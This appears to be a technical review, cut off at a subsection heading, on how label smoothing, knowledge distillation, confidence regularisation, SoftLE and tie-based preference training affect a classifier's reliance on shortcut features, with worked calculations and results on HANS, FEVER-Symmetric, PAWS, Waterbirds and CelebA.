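# Label smoothing and distilled soft labels as ways to reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcut features

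## Hard labels, soft labels and shortcut features

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training gives each example a hard label, which puts all the probability on one class. Label smoothing and knowledge distillation instead use soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. Engineers adopted label smoothing because it curbs overconfidence and often improves accuracy slightly, and distillation because it compresses a large network into a small one. Researchers disagree about whether soft labels also make a classifier less reliant on shortcut features, which happen to correlate with the label in the training data but fail to predict it elsewhere.

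Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Nearly all the waterbirds in its training set appear in front of water, and nearly all the landbirds in front of land. The network can then get most of its training images right from the background alone, and it will tend to classify a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird. The background is a shortcut feature (many papers say "spurious feature") because it predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The bird itself is the core feature because its link with the label holds in every setting of interest. A gull over the sea is a shortcut-aligned example because its background is typical of its class, while the gull in the bamboo forest is shortcut-conflicting.

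### Why hard labels keep pushing logits apart

For each class $k$ the network computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training then lowers the cross-entropy between the target $q$ and the prediction $p$:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k.$$

With a hard label, only the true class $y$ contributes to the sum, so the loss is $-\log p_y$. It reaches zero only at $p_y = 1$, which no finite logits can produce.

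*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit as $p_k - q_k$. For the true class this is $p_y - 1$, which shrinks towards zero as the network grows more confident but stays negative. The example therefore keeps pushing its true logit up and the others down, though more weakly as $p_y$ nears 1. Szegedy and colleagues worried about overfitting, and about the network becoming too confident to adapt well to further training.

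With hard labels, any feature that widens the gap between the true class's logit and the others lowers the loss, even if the feature is a shortcut. In the bird data, the background widens this gap on nearly every image, including images that the network could already classify from the bird.

### Label smoothing and its finite gap

The remedy that Szegedy and colleagues proposed mixes each hard label with the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, using a smoothing weight $\alpha$:

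$$q'_k = (1-\alpha)\,q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With $K$ classes and a smoothing weight of $\alpha$, label smoothing gives the true class a target of $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class $\alpha/K$. An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used $\alpha = 0.1$, so the target was 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A decade later, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives 0.1 as the typical weight.

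The change looks slight, but it moves the minimum of the loss from infinity to a finite point. The gradient is now $p_k - q'_k$, and it vanishes where the prediction equals the smoothed target. Under the softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, $p_y/p_k = e^{z_y - z_k}$. Setting that ratio equal to the ratio of the two targets gives

$$z_y - z_k = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\!\left(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right).$$

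For $\alpha = 0.1$, the smoothed loss is lowest when the gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones is 2.94 with two classes, 3.33 with three and 9.1 with a thousand. Larger gaps increase the loss. With three classes and equal wrong logits, widening the gap from 3.33 to 10 lowers the hard-label loss from 0.069 to 0.00009 but raises the smoothed loss from 0.29 to 0.67.

Trained networks settle near this value in practice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same image network with and without smoothing and measured the gap between its largest output and the average of the rest. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value and included fewer extreme values. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined the activations from which the network computes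 its logits. The examples of a class formed a broad cloud when the network was trained on hard labels, but smoothing drew them into a tight cluster about equally far from each of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two networks were almost equally accurate (86.8% without smoothing, 86.7% with it), so the difference in geometry does not show up in ordinary test scores.

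*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses the cause of this clustering in linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, training on hard labels drives its weights towards infinity, and the examples nearest the boundary determine the direction of the weights. Smoothing gives every example the same finite target for its logit. A linear model can rarely match that target on every example, so training clusters the logits as tightly around it as possible. The smoothed loss therefore depends directly on how much a feature varies within a class (its within-class variance).

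Label smoothing gives every image with the same hard label the same soft label. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gull over the sea and the gull in the bamboo both get 0.95 for waterbird and 0.05 for landbird.

### Knowledge distillation, temperature and self-distillation

In knowledge distillation, the soft label comes from another model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*) trained a small network, the student, on the output probabilities of a teacher, which was a large network or a group of networks. They argued that the probabilities of the wrong classes also hold information. For example, a photograph of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. These non-target probabilities, also known as dark knowledge, also vary between images of the same class. For one handwritten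 2, a teacher may assign a probability of $10^{-6}$ to 3 and $10^{-9}$ to 7, and for another 2 the reverse.

Numbers that small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ gives softer probabilities. Teacher and student use the same $T$ during training, and the student goes back to $T=1$ afterwards. Where the true labels are available, the loss can include them as well. With $\lambda$ as the mixing weight it reads

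$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H(q,\,p) + \lambda\,T^2\,H\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(T),\,p(T)\big).$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the hard label than on the soft targets. Müller and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ in their distillation comparisons, which removes the true labels from the loss.

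The table gives the target for one photograph of a BMW in a three-class problem. It uses invented teacher logits of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot.

| Target | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Teacher, $T = 1$ | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| Teacher, $T = 4$ | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

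At temperature $T=1$, the teacher's target is nearly a hard label. At $T=4$, it is softer than the smoothed label and keeps the ranking of the classes by probability. Label smoothing loses the ranking among the wrong classes because it gives them all the same probability.

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, write the targets for label smoothing and distillation in the same form, as $(1-\alpha)$ times the hard label plus $\alpha$ times a soft target. The soft target is the teacher's prediction in distillation and the uniform distribution in label smoothing. Label smoothing is therefore equivalent to distillation from a teacher that outputs uniform probabilities for any input, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) also points out.

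*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Hamidi and Yang, 2025) cites a proof that distillation turns into label smoothing as the temperature $T$ goes to infinity. This happens if the temperature applies only to the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities then flatten towards uniform. In the original recipe, where the student has the same temperature and the $T^2$ factor restores the gradient, the student instead learns to match the teacher's logits one by one, once each set has been centred on zero. A high temperature can therefore either remove the teacher's information or make all of it count, depending on the recipe. The paper also uses the fact that dividing logits by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one, so one can soften a teacher's output without access to its logits.

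A teacher's soft labels vary from image to image, so they can pass the teacher's reliance on a shortcut to the student. A teacher that relies on the background might assign a waterbird probability of 0.99 to a gull over the sea and 0.6 to a gull in bamboo. With only two classes, the student can't learn a ranking of the wrong classes, but it is still trained to reproduce the difference between 0.99 and 0.6, which comes from the background.

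Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how much information soft labels can convey. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels without regularisation made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets at $T=20$, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias term for that class. Soft labels can evidently convey information that is missing from the smaller network's training images, and nothing in the method restricts this information to core features.

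In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the aim is no longer compression. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used the language model BERT-base as both teacher and student. Sharing an architecture makes an experiment on shortcuts cleaner, because a change in the student's behaviour cannot come from a smaller network.

### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

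In-distribution accuracy, measured on new examples from the same source as the training data, doesn't reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those examples too. Researchers can instead add an out-of-distribution test set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, or split a single test set into groups and measure accuracy on the worst-performing one. The language tasks below use the first method, and the image tasks use the second.

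| Training data | Question (number of classes) | Shortcut | Test for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? (3) | Shared words suggest "yes" | HANS |
| FEVER | Does the evidence support a claim? (3) | Telltale words in the claim | FEVER-Symmetric |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? (2) | Shared words suggest "yes" | PAWS |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? (2) | Background | Worst group |
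| CelebA | Blond hair or not? (2) | Gender | Worst group |

Each MNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. HANS contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share words but differ in meaning. Utama and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI with the standard method and got 84.3% accuracy on MNLI but 61.1% on HANS, where guessing would get about half. HANS accuracy was 72.4% on pairs like the one about the doctor, which share words in a different order, and 52.7% on pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".

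FEVER-Symmetric contains examples written by hand so that cues in the claim can lead to the wrong verdict. PAWS consists of question pairs that share many words, though most are not duplicates. Models trained on QQP do worse on PAWS than random guessing.

These out-of-distribution scores can mislead. A model that answered "not a duplicate" to every pair would score well on PAWS overall, so Utama and colleagues report duplicates and non-duplicates separately. They also raise the possibility that some remedies merely bias a model in another direction. A gain on HANS or PAWS is more convincing when accuracy on MNLI or QQP stays about the same.

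The standard measure for the image tasks is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut value where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

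The network they trained in the usual way classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group. It had fitted the rare training images but had not learned to classify new ones reliably.

More recent figures for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under ordinary training vary considerably. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list 62.6%, while Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, got 73.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A method that claims a gain of a few points therefore needs a baseline from the same laboratory and more than one run. Jo and colleagues also note that three landbird species are mislabelled as "waterbird". After they corrected the labels, the worst-group accuracy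 of one robust training method rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits with a naturally occurring shortcut. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Luo and colleagues report that ordinary training reaches 95.5% accuracy on average and 44.6% in the worst group. The test set has only 180 images of blond men, so when they are the worst group, one image changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

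### Three views

Researchers disagree about how softer targets affect a classifier's reliance on shortcut features. Utama and colleagues hold that their approach, confidence regularisation, weakens this reliance by softening targets mainly on the examples that the shortcut alone can solve. Others are more pessimistic about uniform label smoothing, citing a theorem that it favours whichever feature varies less within a class, which may be the shortcut. A third view is that the effect of distillation depends on the teacher, because a student inherits its teacher's shortcuts and can end up with lower worst-group accuracy than the teacher.

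## The view that softening the labels of shortcut-solvable examples weakens the shortcut

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why Utama and colleagues soften labels selectively.

### Why it matters which labels become softer

A hypothetical dataset has 100 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. The bird always indicates the right label, and the background does so in 90 photographs. A feature's usefulness can be measured by its excess over chance, which is the average probability that the targets assign to the class the feature indicates, minus the 0.5 that a useless feature would get. With hard labels, this excess is 0.5 for the bird and 0.4 for the background.

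Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ gives every true class a target of 0.9. This shrinks both excesses by a fifth, the bird's to 0.4 and the background's to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 - 0.5 = 0.32$. If instead the true-class target drops to 0.6 on only the 90 shortcut-aligned images, and the 10 shortcut-conflicting images keep their hard labels, the bird's excess is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.14$ and the background's is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 - 0.5 = 0.04$.

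| Targets (illustration) | Bird | Background | Background relative to bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Uniform smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.40 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.6 on the 90 aligned images only | 0.14 | 0.04 | 29% |

If we code each feature as +1 for waterbird and −1 for landbird, this excess is the feature's covariance with the target probability of "waterbird". It is also the size of the first gradient on the feature's weight in a logistic regression that starts from zero, because such a model initially predicts 0.5 for every example. The difference matters most when a network represents the shortcut more strongly than the core feature. If the background signal is twice as large as the bird signal, the bird has the larger first gradient only with targeted softening, where the gradients are 0.14 for bird and 0.08 for background. They are 0.5 and 0.8 with hard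 labels, and 0.4 and 0.64 with uniform smoothing.

Softening the labels also reduces the bird's excess, from 0.5 to 0.14, so the network has less to learn from. If the target on the aligned images drops below about 0.56, the background's excess turns negative and the network starts to associate each background with the opposite class.

The covariance also describes only the start of training. A linear model fitted to the hard labels by least squares ends up with all its weight on the bird, because the background adds nothing once the model uses the bird. Fitting the targeted labels instead gives a weight of 0.3 on the bird and −0.2 on the background. The model now has to use the background, since it must predict 0.6 when the two features agree and 1 when they disagree. Targeted softening therefore leaves the model sensitive to the shortcut but removes most of the early gain from following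 it. This should help networks that would otherwise learn the easy feature first and have little loss left to drive learning of the hard one.

### Confidence regularisation, step by step

Utama and colleagues' method starts with a biased model, a weak classifier given only the shortcut features. For word overlap, its inputs include the fraction of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and how close the word vectors of the two sentences are. For FEVER, its input is the claim without the evidence. The probability it assigns to the true label is the example's bias weight $\beta$. A value near 1 means the shortcut is enough to find the answer, and a value near 0 means the shortcut points to a wrong class.

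Next, a teacher trained on hard labels in the usual way produces class probabilities $\hat p_k$ for every training example. The method flattens these according to the bias weight:

$$q_k = \frac{\hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the teacher's output stays as it is, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the target approaches the uniform distribution. In between, the class order stays the same. For a teacher output of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the formula gives these targets:

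| Bias weight $\beta$ | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

This is in effect distillation with a separate temperature for each example, $T = 1/(1-\beta)$, which is about 1.1 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 5 for $\beta = 0.8$.

In the last step, a student with the teacher's architecture minimises the cross-entropy against these targets, without using the hard labels. This requires no tuning, which is an advantage because test sets such as HANS often lack a separate development set.

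The main alternative at the time was product-of-experts. It multiplies the main model's probabilities $p$ by the biased model's probabilities $b$, rescales them, and trains this combined prediction on the hard label. At test time, the main model predicts alone. During training, the main model learns little from an example that the shortcut can solve. Suppose the biased model gives the true class 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while the main model still gives each class one third. The combined prediction for the true class is already 0.9, so the gradient on the true logit is −0.1, compared with −0.67 in ordinary training. Once the main model also gives the true class 0.9, the gradient is only −0.006.

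Confidence regularisation with a target of 0.47 starts with a similar gradient, −0.14, but at a confidence of 0.9 the gradient is +0.43, which pushes the confidence back down. The student still learns which class is right on these examples, but it is penalised for being too confident.

Utama and colleagues found that product-of-experts lost MNLI accuracy mainly on examples the shortcut could solve. When they added the biased model back at test time, MNLI accuracy recovered to the baseline, but HANS accuracy fell back to its original low level.

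### Results on MNLI and FEVER

Confidence regularisation raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Product-of-experts did about as well on HANS (69.2%) but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set.

The gain on HANS was uneven. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% on pairs whose hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". It rose only from 72.4% to 73.3% on pairs whose hypothesis uses the premise's words in a different order.

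A second version targeted another shortcut in MNLI, telltale words in the hypothesis. It was tested on a "hard" subset of MNLI, the examples that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. Accuracy on that subset rose from 76.8% to 78.3%, and accuracy on MNLI as a whole did not fall. Product-of-experts reached 79.8% on the hard subset but again lost accuracy on the full set.

These results fit the covariance argument, but other explanations are possible, because the method changes two things at once. The student learns from a teacher, and shortcut-solvable examples get softer targets. Utama and colleagues therefore tested each part separately:

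| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation without the scaling | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Hard labels, weighted by the scaled probability of the true class | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 |

In the weighted version, an example whose scaled target is 0.47 counts about half as much as one whose target is 0.87, but both keep their hard labels. This weighting alone gave 4.2 of the 8 points, and self-distillation alone gave 3.3. The two gains add up to 7.5, so distillation plus a lower weight on shortcut-solvable examples could explain nearly all of the improvement, with no special role for the softness of the targets.

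Self-distillation with example weights would separate these explanations, but Utama and colleagues did not run that experiment. Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) ran a very similar one on question answering in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*. One of their methods scales the teacher's probabilities as above, and the other keeps those probabilities unchanged but multiplies the distillation loss by one minus the bias weight. They trained a model with each method on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions to be answered from a text, and measured how often its answers exactly matched the correct ones. Scaling gained 1.29 points on Natural Questions and an average of 2.36 on six other datasets, while weighting gained 1.24 and 1.72. When they trained on five datasets together, weighting gained slightly more on the six others, 1.28 points against 1.14. Softer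 targets therefore had no consistent advantage in these experiments over giving the same examples less weight. The teacher's probabilities did help, since the weighting method lost 1.95 points on the six other datasets when it used the correct answers instead.

Softening improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MNLI, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two, fell from 9.0 to 5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for product-of-experts. Almost any method that makes an overconfident network less confident will lower this error, so the drop is weak evidence that the model relies less on shortcuts. Utama and colleagues found better evidence in HANS pairs where the overlap suggests the wrong answer. The student was less confident on these pairs than ordinary BERT, and when it was confident, it was more likely to be right.

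The method raised accuracy from 57.9% to 60.5% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and from 64.4% to 66.2% on the second. Accuracy on FEVER itself also rose slightly.

### When the shortcut solves most of the training set

The method worked far less well on paraphrase detection. Ordinary BERT trained on QQP labelled only 9.8% of the non-duplicates in PAWS correctly. Confidence regularisation raised this to 19.8% but lowered accuracy on the duplicates from 96.9% to 91.0%. Product-of-experts got 49.9% of the non-duplicates right but only 71.0% of the duplicates. On QQP itself, confidence regularisation lowered accuracy on duplicates by 3.4 points.

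Utama and colleagues traced the weak result to the training data. Word overlap alone gives the right label for almost 80% of the QQP training examples, and 53% of all the training examples have a bias weight above 0.8, compared with only 12% on MNLI. With two classes, a teacher output of 0.97 and $\beta = 0.9$, the target for the true class is 0.59. If half the training set has targets like this, the student gets little information about what a paraphrase is.

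If this explanation is right, the method should improve when the training data contains more examples that the shortcut cannot solve. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training set and tested on 10,000 others. Confidence regularisation reached 77.05% overall, compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT with the same extra data.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem in question answering. One shortcut there is to look for the answer in the sentence most similar to the question, and a model given only that sentence answers 51% of Natural Questions correctly. When they used confidence regularisation against this shortcut alone, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 63.66% to 58.32%, and average accuracy on the six other datasets rose by only 0.29 points.

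To address this, they softened fewer examples. They trained four biased models, each for a different shortcut, and used the smallest of the four weights, so an example's target stayed nearly unchanged unless all four shortcuts could solve the example. They also reduced the weight of any shortcut that worked on a large share of the data. The gains of 1.29 and 2.36 points came from this version.

The six other datasets are a less strict test than HANS, because nobody designed them to make a particular shortcut fail. The single-sentence model still answers 58% of the questions in one of them, and accuracy on that dataset barely improved. The method also had almost no effect when Wu and colleagues trained on news articles, where all four shortcuts solve only 1% of the examples. Targeted softening therefore seems to need a training set in which the shortcut is common enough to mislead the model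 but can't solve many of the examples.

### SoftLE and its extra class

A biased model requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. Soft Label Encoding, or SoftLE, tries to do without this knowledge. He, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, train an ordinary teacher on hard labels and treat its confidence as a sign that it used a shortcut. If the teacher's confidence $c$ exceeds a threshold of about 0.9, they compute a shortcut degree

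$$s = \log_{1.48}(c + 0.2),$$

with constants that they give in their 2023 preprint of the paper. The shortcut degree is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.44 at 0.99. Below the threshold, the example keeps its hard label.

He and colleagues assign the probability $s$ to an additional dummy class instead of spreading it over the wrong classes, so a three-class label of (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, $1-s$, 0, $s$). The student warms up on hard labels for two epochs, then trains on the new labels. At test time it ignores the dummy class and predicts the most probable real class.

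| Test set | Confidence regularisation | SoftLE |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 → 84.3 | 84.5 → 81.2 |
| HANS | 61.1 → 69.1 | 62.4 → 68.1 |
| FEVER | 85.8 → 86.4 | 85.6 → 87.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9 → 60.5 | 55.1 → 60.3 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 → 66.2 | 62.2 → 66.9 |

Each cell gives the paper's own baseline accuracy, then the accuracy with its method. On FEVER, SoftLE improved all three scores. Its gains on the symmetric sets look larger than those of confidence regularisation, but its baselines were lower and the final accuracies are about the same. On MNLI, SoftLE gained 5.7 points on HANS but lost 3.3 on the original task, the trade-off Utama and colleagues had set out to avoid. With RoBERTa, a stronger model based on BERT, it gained 4.0 and 2.8 points on the two symmetric sets and lost 0.2 on FEVER. He and colleagues copied the figures for rival methods from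 earlier papers, so their comparison does not replicate confidence regularisation.

Their explanation for the gains is that a prediction combines what the shortcut implies about the label with what the remaining features imply. A softer label, they argue, lowers the part that comes from the shortcut, so the student has to get more from the rest. This can be checked by factoring the softmax. Let $p_d$ be the student's probability for the dummy class, and let $r_y = p_y/(1-p_d)$ be its probability for the true class among the real classes only. Since $p_y = (1-p_d)\,r_y$, the loss splits into two parts:

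$$-(1-s)\log p_y - s\log p_d = \underbrace{-(1-s)\log r_y}_{\text{weighted hard-label loss}} \;\underbrace{-\,(1-s)\log(1-p_d) - s\log p_d}_{\text{predicting } s}.$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy on the real classes, weighted by $1-s$. It is lowest at $r_y = 1$, as with a hard label, so SoftLE moves no probability from one real class to another. The second part is a yes-or-no task in which the student predicts the shortcut degree. This task also affects the real logits, but only while $p_d$ differs from $s$. SoftLE is thus closer to the weighted version in the ablation of Utama and colleagues than to their full method. If $s$ measures shortcut use, the second task even rewards the student for detecting the shortcut.

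The weights are mild, with an example counting between 0.53 and 0.76 times as much as any other when the teacher is confident. They also apply to nearly every example, since He and colleagues report that the FEVER teacher was over the threshold on more than 90% of ordinary test examples by the time it began to converge, and on around 80% of examples in the symmetric sets. They take this difference as evidence that confidence reflects shortcut use. But a teacher is also confident about examples that are easy for other reasons, such as a sharp photograph of a duck, and it may be less confident on the symmetric sets because they are unfamiliar. The bias weight of Utama and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because their biased model never sees the core feature. Counting easy examples less, whatever makes them easy, could also explain the lost accuracy on MNLI. He and colleagues acknowledge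 that measuring the shortcut degree needs more work.

The benefit of the warm-up is harder to reconcile with their account. Without the warm-up, SoftLE gained 2.6 and 1.7 points on the two symmetric sets, about half or less of what it gained with it. Yet He and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models pick up shortcuts in the first iterations, so two epochs of hard labels ought to be a bad way to start. They suggest that the student first uses superficial features and then learns not to depend on them alone. Each symmetric set has only about 700 pairs, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.8 points, and they report no repeated runs. The smaller differences may therefore be noise.

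### Ties between equally good answers

Recent work has applied targeted softening to preference training, in which a language model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Deciding which answer is better is a two-class problem, and its shortcuts include length, formatting and agreement with the user. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in such features. They choose the winner of each tie at random, so the average target is 50/50.

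Their theory covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They study a model whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and $w$ the weights that the model learns. DPO is then logistic regression with the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = w\cdot\Delta\phi$ is the margin between the two answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. As long as margins stay small, the weights settle where

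$$\Sigma\,w = 2\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}].$$

A model can put weight on a shortcut for two reasons. The preferred answers may have more of the shortcut feature on average, for example by being longer. The shortcut may also be correlated with the core features across pairs, so that length gets some of the weight that should go to quality. Moya and colleagues prove that either condition generically leaves a nonzero weight on the shortcut, however much training data there is.

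The bird illustration is an exception, which the word "generically" allows. Treated as a set of comparisons, it meets both conditions, but the equation gives the background a weight of exactly zero. This happens whenever the shortcut's average lead equals what its correlation with the core features predicts. The shortcut keeps some weight if it helps predict the label in a way that the linear core features miss, for example because annotators favour longer answers.

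On a tie, the core features are equal and the margin comes entirely from the shortcut. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Suppose the model favours the longer of two equally good answers with a margin of 2. If the random label agrees, the gradient raises the margin with a strength of 0.12. If it disagrees, the gradient lowers the margin with a strength of 0.88. Over many ties the second effect wins, and the weight on length shrinks. No core feature differs within the pair, so the tie does not directly push on any core weight.

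This mechanism differs from that of confidence regularisation. Softening the labels of the shortcut-aligned bird photographs reduced the background's covariance with the label, but also much of the bird's. Ties add nothing to $\mu$ because their random labels cancel out, so they don't change the relative size of the first gradients. They contribute to $\Sigma$ instead, where they penalise only the shortcut weights.

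Moya and colleagues bound the effect for the simple case in which the shortcut features vary equally in all directions. If ties make up a share $t$ of the training data, and the shortcut varies $v$ times as much within ties as within ordinary pairs, the shortcut weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t)+t\,v}$$

of their former size. With 25% ties and $v = 5$, this is 0.375. The proof also assumes small margins and a regularity condition on the data.

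In Moya and colleagues' experiments, linear models followed the formula closely. Small neural networks, which fall outside the theory, behaved similarly. When the link between shortcut and preference was reversed at test time, a network trained on ordinary pairs got about 25% of comparisons right, and more data did not help. A network trained on data with 25% ties got about 70% right.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age correlated with quality during training.

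| Training | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The gain of more than 20 points, with no loss on the original task, is larger than any in the MNLI and FEVER experiments, but the setting was much easier. Moya and colleagues knew which features were shortcuts, and they built ties that differed in those features as much as possible. Quality and style are rarely so easy to separate in real answers. The ties did not have to be exact, however, since the hotels in each pair were only nearly equal in quality.

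In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each tie would reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent on it, and some ties increase reliance once the other weights have readjusted. In linear models, their formula correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties, including every tie it predicted would increase reliance.

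The formula requires knowing the shortcut, but choosing the ties with the largest margins worked about as well. With 500 ties chosen by margin, the hotel model got 92.1% of comparisons right when the shortcut was reversed, against 74.6% with 500 randomly chosen ties. On a second task, in which the safer of two real answers usually contained more emojis, the model got 68.4% right with ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with random ties. The researchers had also planted the shortcuts in these experiments.

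For pairs that differ only in style, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels the answer with the less favoured style as the winner instead of assigning labels at random. This is meant to cancel the average bias in the ordinary pairs, so the labels have to match the size of that bias. Random labels don't need this calibration, but they leave the bias unchanged. The paper does not compare the two approaches directly.

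Two earlier methods for training reward models provide evidence from real preference data. Reward models score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt with two answers to other prompts and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful, so a preference between them can only come from features such as length or format. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also uses ties between answers to an irrelevant question, with a target of about 0.5, and reports gains of up to 5.4 points on RewardBench.

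Both methods combine the ties with other training pairs. Liu and colleagues add pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer written for a different prompt, and Srivastava and colleagues add answers that a language model has improved or degraded. Their headline gains therefore don't show how much the ties' 50/50 targets contribute on natural data.

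## The view that uniform label smoothing can strengthen a shortcut

In the bird illustration, uniform smoothing did not change how useful the background was relative to the bird. Chidambaram and Ge (2025), in *For Better or for Worse?*, argue that smoothing can make a model rely more on a shortcut. They prove that smoothing a linear model's labels moves its weight to whichever feature varies less within a class, and they test this on images in which that feature is a shortcut.

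### A constant feature and a varying one

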